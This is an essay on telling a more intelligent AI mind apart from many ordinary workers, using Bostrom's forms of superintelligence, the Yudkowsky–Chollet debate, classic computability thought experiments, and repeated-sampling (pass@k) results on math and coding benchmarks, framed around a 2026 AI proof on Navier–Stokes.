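# Telling superior intelligence apart from more workers

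## What it means to be more intelligent, faster or more numerous

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can outdo people by thinking better, by thinking faster, or by running as many copies at once. Developers train a new model to get a better mind, use quicker hardware to get a faster one, and rent more of the same hardware to run more copies. Quality is how hard a problem a single mind can solve, regardless of its speed or the number of copies. Speed is how much thinking one mind does, one step after another, in a given time. Number is how many minds of the same quality and speed work at once. A worker is one person or one running copy of an AI model.

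A mathematical proof from September 2026 combined all of these advantages in a way that makes them hard to separate. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. On September 8, the AI company OpenAI published a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the proof came from a system of agents, which are copies of a model that read, run code and message one another without a person directing each step. The proof took about 88 hours, and a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, took another 17.

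The proof could be credited to a better model, to more agents or to faster ones. OpenAI had been training the model only since August 28, rated it significantly more capable than its GPT-6 Astra, and switched the agents to a further-trained version partway through. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once, which over 88 hours adds up to a century of unbroken work. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (word fragments) on the problem, an average of some 40 tokens a second each, while a person speaks two or three words a second.

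OpenAI's staff also helped the agents by giving different groups different versions of the problem and carrying the most useful ideas from group to group. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the agents' approach to earlier work by two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built breakdowns out of infinitely many smooth layers and lacked only a smooth force to drive them.

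On October 6, OpenAI published results on 372 more open problems. These give a clue about the internal model from the Navier–Stokes work, which OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits with the results. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported that most came from one agent answering one prompt. Each result took on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens. The agents in the Navier–Stokes group wrote an average of 13 million tokens each, so a typical October result took about as much thinking as one of those 10,000 agents did.

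That is decent evidence for quality, since a single copy of the model can evidently answer questions that specialists had failed to answer. It doesn't settle the September case, because the October problems were different, the model got results on only 372 of the roughly 4,000 it tried, and at least one of the most striking results, on the Riemann zeta function, did not come from the standard procedure. Attempts at Navier–Stokes by one agent alone and by 10,000 copies of an older model would help distinguish the explanations, but OpenAI described neither.

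### Bostrom's three forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the distinction in chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about minds that greatly outperform people in virtually every domain. EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* follows Bostrom in defining a speed superintelligence as one that does whatever a typical human mind does, only much faster. The outside world would seem very slow to it. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* uses the book's definition of a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects that far outperforms every existing cognitive system over many very general domains. Adding members or organizing them better can improve such a system.

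Quality is harder to define. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines it as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", which depends almost entirely on what "qualitatively" means. Bostrom explained it by analogy with the gap between people and other animals, or between people who have some particular mental capacity and people who lack it. *Superintelligence 5*, the notes for a 2014 online reading group on his book, describes a quality superintelligence as one that can do intellectual work that people in practice can't. It need not be better or faster at the work they can do.

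Each form suits different tasks. A collective does well on work that splits into parts, while a fast mind does well on work that doesn't. Bostrom called the tasks a system can do by itself its direct reach. A system can also build another system and hand the job over to it. A large collective could design a better mind, and a better mind could design faster hardware or copy itself. Bostrom called everything a system can get done this way its indirect reach, and he thought it was the same for all three forms because each could eventually lead to the others.

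The claim that faster, more numerous and more intelligent minds have equal indirect reach rests on a large assumption, that fast or numerous ordinary minds can directly design a better one. If they can't, a collective of ordinary minds remains limited to what it can already do. If they can, someone who sees only a finished result can't tell whether a crowd produced it or first built a more intelligent mind that did. The time and resources used may reveal which happened.

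The organizer of the reading group doubted that collective intelligence belongs on the list. A baker can improve by baking cakes faster, baking more of them or baking better ones, and a mind can do the same things faster or do better things. Adding members looked to the organizer like a means to one or the other, and an inferior one, because the parts have to split the work and communicate, and no single part finishes any sooner. One person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times faster, while ten people searching side by side would be only a bit faster than one. A group does bring varied knowledge and approaches, though a single fast mind could try varied approaches in turn.

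This seems right as a description of results, because outsiders only see work that is faster or better. But someone asking about causes still needs to consider the number of agents separately. The 10,000 agents may have produced a better proof, or the same proof sooner, and in either case it would matter a good deal whether 100 could have done it.

The group also noted that Bostrom measures speed and quality against a human mind, but measures a collective against the collectives of the early twenty-first century. By that second standard, a company that easily outthinks any individual is not a superintelligence, because it only matches other companies. The result also depends on the period used as a baseline, and Bostrom allowed that present-day humanity might come close to superintelligence compared with humanity in the Pleistocene. These different standards make the three forms hard to compare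 without a common unit, and one ordinary worker can serve as that unit.

### The quality view and the numbers view

On the quality view, a better mind can do things that no practical number of lesser workers can. Bostrom's third form presupposes this view. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defended it in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He wrote that someone in 1517 who was shown the design of a modern air conditioner could not recognize it as a way to cool a house, because they wouldn't know how temperature depends on pressure. A whole town of such people would do no better. But the example also counts against the quality view, because people with much the same brains as those of 1517 did work out this relationship, given a few centuries and one another's books.

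Yudkowsky also cited the chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of opponents who coordinated in an online forum, led by four chess masters. He attributed their defeat to human speech being a slow and narrow channel between brains. If he is right, the game is mostly evidence of how badly people combine their thinking. The Navier–Stokes agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem, and we can't assume that they combine their thinking equally badly.

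The numbers view holds that a superior mind's advantage amounts to that of many ordinary workers, well organized. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras neural-network library, came close to this view in his November 27, 2017 essay "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion". An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which an AI slightly better than people designs a better one, which designs a better one still. Chollet thought the idea rested on a misunderstanding of intelligence. In passages quoted in the MIRI reply, he says that most human problem-solving happens outside the individual brain, in books, computers, mathematics and science, and that "our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves." He pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs don't gain exceptional control over their surroundings or solve the major outstanding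 problems. In his view, any superhuman AI would be the work of civilization as a whole.

Chollet agrees with the numbers view that organized ordinary minds, with their accumulated tools, produce most of the progress, and that better brains would not change its pace much. But he never wrote that one genius equals some number of ordinary people. He also wrote that communication between the parts of a system slows its progress, so he did not claim that any large group of workers would be enough.

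Yudkowsky answered that geniuses are poor evidence about minds in general. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's, or 10,000 times faster, and nobody would have concluded from the cleverest chimpanzee's limits that no human could reach the Moon. He added that a machine had already surpassed all of human civilization at chess. A defender of Chollet can reply that many engineers built that machine, which is an example of Bostrom's indirect reach, because ordinary minds got there by first making a better player. Yudkowsky and Chollet both accept that crowds have built everything so far, but they disagree about whether a better mind, once it exists, would still need the crowd.

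### The exchange rate and behavioural evidence

The disagreement becomes easier to test one task at a time. Let P(n, T) be the best performance that n ordinary workers can reach on a task in time T, and let B(T) be the performance of one better mind. The exchange rate is the smallest n for which P(n, T) ≥ B(T), which is the number of ordinary workers needed to match the better mind. Performance often rises as workers join and then levels off. If it levels off below B(T), no number of workers is enough and the rate is infinite. The quality view predicts infinite or impractically large rates on some tasks that matter, while the numbers view predicts rates that an organization could afford.

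The definition has to include a time limit. Quanta Magazine reported that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, using a variety of AI models, had a Lean-checked proof of breakdown for the Euler equations (fluid flow without viscosity) by August 22, after most of a year of slow progress. Nearly 100 of OpenAI's agents spent about 50 hours on a different version of the Euler question. In November the pair announced a Navier–Stokes solution stronger than OpenAI's, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The problems and models differ too much to calculate a rate from these results. Still, OpenAI's use of 10,000 agents may reflect its hurry as much as the difficulty of the mathematics.

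Evidence about the rate is behavioural if an observer can collect it without examining the system's internals, such as a model's learned parameters or the activity inside a network or a brain. It includes outputs, the time taken, the resources used and the errors made. The number of copies counts as a resource because it appears on the bill. Outputs alone would be weak evidence, because a sealed room that returns a correct proof after 88 hours could hold one superb mathematician or many middling ones. Yudkowsky thought it "matters little" whether a hundred agents or a single one lies behind coherent behaviour, because the practical consequences are the same. That is reasonable for someone facing the system today, but less so for someone who must estimate the resources needed for the next result.

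Adding more clerks helps catch mistakes caused by inattention, but it doesn't correct a misconception that all of them share.

### Three tasks, three rates

Suppose an exceptionally intelligent mind sorts letters by postcode. Ordinary clerks can already read a postcode, so its intelligence adds little beyond avoiding a few mistakes, and one or two clerks can match it. If the mind is also ten times as fast as a clerk, matching it takes ten clerks, or perhaps eleven if someone has to divide the pile.

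If a calculation consists of a million separate sums, about a thousand clerks, plus some checkers, can match a mind that calculates a thousand times as fast as one clerk. But squaring a number, keeping the last ten digits, squaring those, and repeating this a million times is a serial task, in which each step needs the result of the one before. A second clerk who works by the same steps has nothing to do until the first has finished. If only the fast mind can meet the deadline, no number of these clerks can replace it, even though its only advantage is speed. Without a deadline, one clerk is enough. So the fact that no number of workers can match a mind doesn't show that it is more intelligent unless speed has been ruled out as the reason.

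Extra speed can also lose value when thinkers have to wait for slower processes. Yudkowsky guessed that AI researchers running a thousand times faster might speed up progress only fiftyfold, because their experiments would still take computer time.

Whether more workers can match a better mind at finding a new proof depends on how likely an ordinary worker is to find it. Suppose each worker has an independent chance p of succeeding in the time allowed, and a verifier (any procedure that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones) picks out the success. The chance that at least one of n workers succeeds is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. To match a better mind that succeeds half the time, the group needs about 693 workers if p is one in a thousand and about 693,000 if p is one in a million, and it can't succeed at any size if p is zero.

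An observer can't easily tell whether the chance p that an attempt succeeds is tiny or zero. After a thousand failed attempts, the observer can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about three in a thousand. Workers might then need hundreds of attempts on average to succeed, or millions, or no number might be enough. Theory bears on whether p can be exactly zero for workers with unlimited time and paper, since any of them could in principle carry out any computation by hand.

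## Whether enough workers could in principle do anything a better mind does

One argument holds that enough people with enough time could produce whatever a better mind produces, because a mind's thinking is a computation and people can carry out any computation with pencil and paper. This equivalence argument doesn't require a crowd, since one immortal clerk could do all the work and extra clerks would only save time. It therefore gives little support to the numbers view, which is about crowds that an organization could afford. But if sound, it would rule out the most extreme version of the quality view, that a better mind does things ordinary people could never do at all.

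### What a clerk can compute

In the first half of the twentieth century, a "computer" was usually a person employed to do calculations. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described this person as following fixed rules from a book, with unlimited paper and no authority to deviate from them in any detail. He said digital computers were intended to do anything such a person could do. Speed aside, he wrote, one digital computer can do the work of all the others if it has enough storage and the right program.

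The premise about pencil and paper is the safer one. Computation here means whatever a Turing machine can do. A Turing machine, which Turing described in 1936, is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite list of instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* explains that a person with enough time and paper can work through those instructions without insight or ingenuity. The Church–Turing thesis is the converse claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever a person can work out by rote.

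It is less certain that a mind's thinking is a computation. Turing proved that one universal machine can compute whatever any other Turing machine can, which leaves open whether brains do something that no Turing machine could. Many writers have credited him with proving that such a machine can simulate a brain, or any physical system, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a mistake. There is little doubt in the case of an AI model, because it already runs as a program on a digital computer. Models usually choose their words partly at random, but Turing allowed for computers that throw dice, and a clerk can also throw dice.

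Real clerks also make mistakes. In a sample conversation in Turing's paper, the respondent takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing may have meant this as a joke about how people calculate. Having several clerks repeat each step can correct such mistakes. Suppose each clerk gets one step in a hundred wrong, independently of the others, and 21 clerks do every step and vote on the answer. The majority will then be wrong about once in 30 million billion steps.

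### A nation that runs one mind

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), the philosopher Ned Block imagined that the government of China persuaded a billion citizens to run one human mind for an hour. Each citizen has a two-way radio and a single rule to follow. When satellites show a certain letter and a certain signal arrives from an artificial body, the citizen radios a signal back and the letter changes. No citizen needs to know what the others are doing. If the rules describe you accurately, the body behaves as you would. Block wanted to raise doubts about whether such a nation would feel anything, but the answer doesn't affect what the body does.

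Block guessed that a billion people might be enough. If each person followed only one rule, they would be too few, because a billion rules can cover at most a billion states of the mind, about as many as 30 binary digits of memory allow. Turing put the memory of the Manchester computer at about 165,000 binary digits, which allows some 10^50,000 states. Giving each person a part of the brain to calculate would be better. A brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, so each person would calculate about a hundred of them.

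Block also considered the objection that the nation would be too slow to hold a conversation. He didn't see why its time scale should matter, since we might one day meet intelligent beings so slow that we could follow them only with time-lapse photography. That is a fair answer when the question is whether something has a mind, but speed matters a great deal here because the exchange rate depends on a deadline.

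### How long one answer would take by hand

A large modern model might plausibly use 100 billion parameters (its learned numbers) to produce each token, with one multiplication and one addition per parameter. That is 200 billion operations per token, or 200 trillion for an answer of 1,000 tokens (about 750 words). At 30 seconds per operation, which is fast for multiplication by hand, one clerk working day and night would need about 190 million years. Writing out the parameters as five-digit numbers would fill about 330 million sheets, with 50 lines of 30 digits on each.

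Adding clerks speeds up the work only up to a point. The model produces tokens one at a time, because each depends on the ones before it. For each token, the numbers pass through a stack of layers, say 100, and each layer needs the results of the previous one. Within a layer, clerks can do many multiplications at once, add the products in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on. Adding ten thousand products this way takes 14 rounds instead of 9,999. If each layer needs 100 rounds in all, a token needs 10,000 rounds and a 1,000-token answer needs 10 million. At 30 seconds a round, the answer takes nine and a half years, however many clerks there are.

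The time for n clerks is therefore roughly W/n + D, where W is the 190 million years of total work and D is the nine and a half years of steps that have to happen in order.

| Clerks | Time for one 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 190 million years |
| 1 million | 200 years |
| 10 million | 29 years |
| 1 billion | just under 10 years |
| no limit | 9.5 years |

A computer running the model at 40 tokens a second, about the rate of the agents in the Navier–Stokes work, finishes in 25 seconds. A better schedule might make the clerks several times faster, but they still could not finish in seconds. The table's times also exclude checking and carrying results between clerks. If handing over each result took a minute, the minimum would be nearly 29 years. If the Navier–Stokes agents ran on a model of this size, the average agent's 13 million tokens would take the clerks over 120,000 years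 at their best pace.

### Who writes the program

So far the clerks have followed the model's program, doing slowly what a chip does quickly, which takes little of their own intelligence. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. He knows no Chinese, but with good enough rules his written answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Some critics replied that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese even if the man doesn't.

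Whoever is right about that, the answers are only as good as the rules, and any equally careful person could take Searle's place and give the same answers. Similarly, if a crowd matches a better mind by running its program, that is no evidence of what those people could do by thinking for themselves, which is what Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree about.

The equivalence argument would be more interesting if the clerks could also write the program. People wrote the training procedures for today's AI models, but computers found the billions of parameters. Bostrom's claim about indirect reach assumes that ordinary minds can keep producing better minds, which is an open question. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with pointing out that an efficient program that passes for a human might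 exist, but finding it might take so much computation that humans could never write it.

For tasks with a verifier, clerks can do without the program by trying every possible answer. Aaronson discusses a 1956 letter in which the logician Kurt Gödel considered this kind of search. To find out whether a statement has a proof of n binary symbols, a computer can check all 2ⁿ strings of that length. So a clerk with unlimited time is certain to find any proof that exists, and anyone who can check a proof has some chance of finding one. But if n is 1,000, the universe will run down long before the search ends.

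Extra clerks barely help with this search, because each additional symbol in a proof doubles the work. All 8 billion people searching in parallel could find proofs only about 33 symbols longer than one person could in the same time. Whether there is a much better general method than search is a form of the P versus NP problem, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The question is still open, but nearly all specialists assume the answer is no.

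### Universal explainers and chimpanzees

The physicist David Deutsch makes a stronger claim than the equivalence argument. He thinks that people are universal explainers, able to understand whatever another mind can and not merely compute it by rote. In *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why AIs would be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans. Deutsch answered that a brain can run any program, within limits of speed and memory, and that people can use the technology behind a faster machine to speed up their own thinking. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that extraterrestrials might grasp ideas that are beyond us, as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch replied that any special hardware for such ideas would itself be a computer, so an artificial device could do the same job for us.

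Patel objected that more than a fifth of Americans in a literacy survey couldn't do things like total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have come up with quantum computing. Deutsch attributed the difference to software. He compared these people to a man who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. He said they could learn such things if their circumstances pushed them to, except for people with brain defects. Patel thought it simpler to suppose that some people have less cognitive power.

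Even if Deutsch is right about what people can eventually understand, that wouldn't do much to support the view that enough workers could do anything a better mind does. He describes giving extra speed and memory to one person, which is different from employing more people. A commenter in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* also objected that limits of quantity can amount to limits of quality, since a truly universal machine needs infinite memory, which people don't have.

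A difference between minds can be large even if it is only a difference in software. Aaronson describes puzzle-solving programs that, when asked to fit 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes with no sharing, try one possibility after another. A person sees at once that there are too many pigeons. Suppose a million clerks also try every arrangement, each checking one every 30 seconds. With 10 pigeons and 9 holes, they finish in about 29 hours. With 20 pigeons and 19 holes, they need about 36 trillion years. Someone with the same kind of brain as the clerks who thinks of comparing the two numbers needs about a second. No practical number of clerks can make up for the missing idea, but a single clerk can solve the problem once told to compare the numbers.

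Yudkowsky's comparison between chimpanzees and people suggests that a crowd might never find the idea it needs. The online essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* calls the analogy pretty compelling. Humans are similar to chimpanzees but a good deal cleverer, and the future of chimpanzees depends on humans. If no number of chimpanzees could have reached the Moon, perhaps no number of people could do what a mind equally far above ours could.

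One problem with the analogy is that chimpanzees are also badly organized. According to Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, they rarely live in groups larger than a hundred, while humans cooperate exceptionally well. Chimpanzees also can't write down what they learn for their great-grandchildren, and a human who grew up without other people's knowledge wouldn't get to the Moon. Some of the gap between chimpanzees and humans therefore comes from how well each species shares knowledge. Still, better brains are presumably part of the reason people share it so well.

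A person can also follow a rule book and a chimpanzee can't, so people already have the ability that the equivalence argument requires. Deutsch thinks there is no higher threshold to cross. He guesses that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a human mind, which would mean that apes lack mainly the program. But being able to run a better program is little use to people who don't have the program. Chimpanzees are decent evidence that adding members to a crowd can fail to help at all when every member lacks the same ability. But we have only one example of such a jump in ability, so they are weak evidence that humans lack one too.

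### Behaviour without thought

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that behaves intelligently without thinking. Only finitely many conversations can fit into an hour of typing. Suppose a large team of programmers lists every one in which one side's replies are sensible. When the questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the questioner's next sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on for an hour. The machine can keep up its side of any conversation, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers had done the thinking beforehand.

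He gave a more practical example of the same problem. A man plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, but he is only copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone who judges him by his moves will credit him with the grandmasters' skill.

A lookup table like this could in principle match an hour of any mind's typing. But the programmers can only list replies that they can think of, or at least recognize as good. If the questioner asks for a proof that nobody has found, a table by ordinary programmers won't contain it unless they write down huge numbers of strings of symbols and check them all. So the table has the same difficulty as the clerks without a program.

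It would also be absurdly large. Block considered an estimate that an hour-long test allows 10^1,500 conversations, assuming 100 sentences with 10^15 meaningful possibilities each. Even a version that stored only one reply to everything the questioner might say would need 10^90 entries to cover six questions, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80).

Aaronson used a similar table against people who claim that no computer could ever pass for a human in conversation. Since the table is finite, he argued, they can't say that this is flatly impossible, only that it would take an astronomical amount of time or memory, or an astronomically long program. The table's size also suggests how to tell it from something that thinks, because it grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, while a system that works out its replies may need only a little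 more time for each new question. An observer who knows roughly how much storage a system has can rule out a full table after a few exchanges. Aaronson reports that some critics of Searle go further and argue that a compact program would have to contain concepts and an ability to reason. He found this extremely interesting but was reluctant to take a position on it.

Block replied that anyone who adds a resource limit to a definition of intelligence has already conceded that internal processing matters as well as behaviour. The limit is also hard to state. If it forbids only tables too big to build, a cleverly designed table might still pass a short test. If it forbids every method whose resource needs grow exponentially, it might exclude people, whose brains may use such methods and only delay the point at which the growth becomes unmanageable. This is a good objection to a definition, but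 it matters less to someone gathering behavioural evidence, which already includes the storage, time and electricity a machine uses.

### What the question leaves out

Aaronson thinks the distinction between polynomial and exponential growth is useful because it lies between two less helpful ones. The distinction between n steps and 2n steps depends too much on the details of the technology, and the distinction between finite and infinite ignores nearly everything people care about, such as whether finding a solution is harder than checking one. The equivalence argument relies entirely on the distinction between finite and infinite. By that argument, a single clerk with the program and unlimited time could produce any AI model's output, whether the model was brilliant or useless.

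The question has an informative answer only if it specifies how many workers there are, how much time they have, how they communicate and what they know at the start. For the Navier–Stokes proof, one could ask whether 10,000 copies of GPT-6 Astra would have found it in 88 hours if they exchanged messages as OpenAI's agents did and started from the published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The answer could change if they had a year, couldn't send messages, or began with a hint about how to build the smooth force.

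## Whether many attempts can match one more capable mind

In the simplest crowd to analyse, each member works on the whole problem alone, and the crowd succeeds if anyone does. As with the workers looking for a new proof, if n workers each succeed independently with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the crowd succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, used this formula to re-examine a psychology experiment that Marjorie Shaw had run some twenty years earlier. Shaw gave three puzzles to 21 students working alone and to five groups of four. The groups did much better, and Shaw credited their discussions. Lorge and Solomon calculated how often the groups would have succeeded if discussion had not helped, so that a group solved a puzzle only when at least one member could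 have solved it alone.

| Puzzle | Students who solved it alone | Predicted for groups | Groups that solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three couples crossing a river | 3 of 21 | 46% | 3 of 5 |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0 of 21 | 0% | 3 of 5 |
| Tower of Hanoi with three disks | 2 of 21 | 33% | 2 of 5 |

The prediction is close for the first and third puzzles, given how few groups there were. It fails for the second, but the fact that none of the 21 students solved that puzzle doesn't mean the true success rate is zero. If 13% of students could solve it, there would still be a one in twenty chance that none of 21 did. At that rate, a group of four would succeed 43% of the time, and three successes in five groups would not be surprising.

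The formula assumes that a group recognizes the right answer when one member finds it, which is reasonable for puzzles like these. Hoppe, in *Individual and Group Memorization and Problem-Solving*, used it as a baseline for judging whether discussion helps. Sometimes it does. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), a team led by Patrick Laughlin asked people to work out which number each of ten letters stood for. On each trial they proposed an equation in letters, saw the answer in letters, and made a guess. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of people working alone. But groups of five did no better than groups of three, and pairs did only as well as two people working separately, as Scientific American reported. Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, also found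 that groups of three beat the best of three individuals on arithmetic puzzles written in letters.

Other tasks show no such bonus. In an experiment in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, groups inferring a rule from examples only matched their best individuals. So the formula is a fair first guess for small groups of people, though talking can raise the true figure somewhat.

### Why a ceiling is hard to prove

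AI researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single problem it is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and for a whole test it is the average across the problems. If p is 0.01 on every problem, 100 attempts solve 63% of them and 500 solve 99%.

Suppose instead that p is 0.02 on half the problems and zero on the rest. The model still solves 1% of problems on its first attempt, so an ordinary test score would not distinguish the two cases. But 100 attempts now solve 43% of the problems, and no number of attempts can exceed the ceiling of 50%. A better mind that solves 60% of the problems on its first attempt therefore has an infinite exchange rate against this model, whereas in the first case 92 attempts would match it.

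It is hard to prove that there is a ceiling on what repeated attempts can solve, because a run of failures is consistent with either a tiny chance of success on each attempt or no chance at all. Even 10,000 failures show only that the chance is probably below 3 in 10,000. If it were 1 in 10,000, the problem would still be unsolved after that many attempts more than a third of the time.

Language models may have no absolute ceiling on what they can solve with enough attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model that gives every possible text some chance of appearing will eventually write the right answer. It succeeds in the same way as a clerk who searches through every possible proof. In practice, it matters whether pass@k levels off within a number of attempts that someone could pay for.

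### Repeated attempts by language models

Brown and colleagues tested models that are now long out of date, but their experiments are still among the clearest on this question. They had models make as many as 10,000 separate attempts at each problem in mathematics and programming. They estimated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If C of N attempts were right, the estimate is 1 − (N−C choose k)/(N choose k), which is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain at least one right one.

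On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults with tests for checking repairs, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. In a comparison that gave every model the same tools, five attempts by the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the faults, while one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7%. The DeepSeek model therefore needed at most five attempts to match one by Claude on this task, and the five together cost about a fifth as much as Claude's one.

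Brown and colleagues also found a pattern that favours the numbers view. When they plotted pass@k against the logarithm of k, models from the same family had similar curves, with the curves of weaker models further to the right. A shift on a logarithmic scale means multiplying the number of attempts by a constant factor. So if a small model needs 20 times as many attempts as a larger one from the same family to solve a tenth of the problems, it should need roughly 20 times as many to solve half of them.

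Other results fit the numbers view less well. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of a set of competition programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. If it had been equally likely to solve every problem, 10,000 attempts would have solved 86%. Its successes must have been concentrated on a few problems, and its chance of solving most of the others in a single attempt must have been far lower. The eight models in the Pythia family, which had probably seen less code in training, solved none of these problems in 10,000 attempts each.

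It isn't always clear what counts as one attempt. Rute (2026), in an online discussion among users of Lean, noted that some developers count each run of a system as a single attempt even if it calls a model thousands of times. The reported values of k can then differ greatly between two systems with similar methods and budgets. An exchange rate in attempts means little unless the attempts use similar amounts of computing, so it is safer to compare total computing as well.

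### Whether training adds abilities or makes them reliable

A model that does better on its first attempt may be able to solve new problems, or it may be more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell which of these happens in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this training, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and its successful attempts are made more likely.

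They compared trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and problems involving pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics set, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine points at 128 attempts. Over one training run, the success rate on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

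Lucky guesses can count as successes at large k, since most mathematics tests check only the final answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models could solve. On a set of grade-school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. They also found that the base models assigned quite high probability to the trained models' solutions, as one would expect if training had mostly selected among solutions the base models could already produce.

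On this evidence, one attempt by a trained model is worth at most tens or hundreds of attempts by its base model. Where the curves cross, k attempts by the base model match k attempts by the trained one, so they more than match a single attempt. The trained model's advantage is still valuable when nobody can check the answers, because the user then has to rely on one attempt and can't make use of the others.

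Distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one, had a different effect. The distilled model in the study scored well above its base model at every k tested, so it seems to have learned to solve problems that the base model almost never solved.

The result for reinforcement learning may depend on the training method. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for the opposite conclusion when a model trains on a curriculum, which is a planned sequence of problems. The sequence could matter because the model learns from its successes. In some of the experiments by Yue and colleagues, the model made eight attempts at each problem during training. If its chance of solving a problem is one in a million, eight attempts almost never produce a success. Practice on easier problems might first raise that chance to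 one in ten. Yue and colleagues limited their claim to current methods and studied fairly small models, so their finding doesn't establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can add.

### Repeated runs on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred difficult, mostly unpublished problems written by professional mathematicians. Guessing is almost useless because the answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions. Epoch AI, the research organization that runs the test, ran GPT-5 on 290 problems from the three easier tiers, 32 times each, for *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025).

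| Runs | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 4 | 39% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 16 | 45% |
| 32 | 46% |

Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, and Epoch AI estimated that the share of problems solved would level off below 50%. All available runs of all models together had solved 57%, with an estimated ceiling of 70%. The models mostly solved the same problems. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other model had solved, while ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the comparison that could search the web, solved 14.

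Epoch AI picked ten of the problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. All 1,000 attempts failed. This rules out the possibility that GPT-5 could solve many of the unsolved problems with a few more attempts, but it rules out little else. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time. Its chance of solving the problem is then 1 in 1,024 per attempt, and it needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of success. If all ten problems were like this, all 1,000 attempts would still fail 38% of the time.

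Later models did solve problems that no earlier model had. FrontierMath's fourth tier consists of research-level problems, 48 of them private. Before GPT-5.2 Pro's run in January 2026, models had solved 13 of the 48 at least once. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15, including four that no model had solved before. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes two more problems solved for the first time, which raised the total to 20. One of those solutions seems to have relied on a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about, so it may owe more to searching than to better mathematics.

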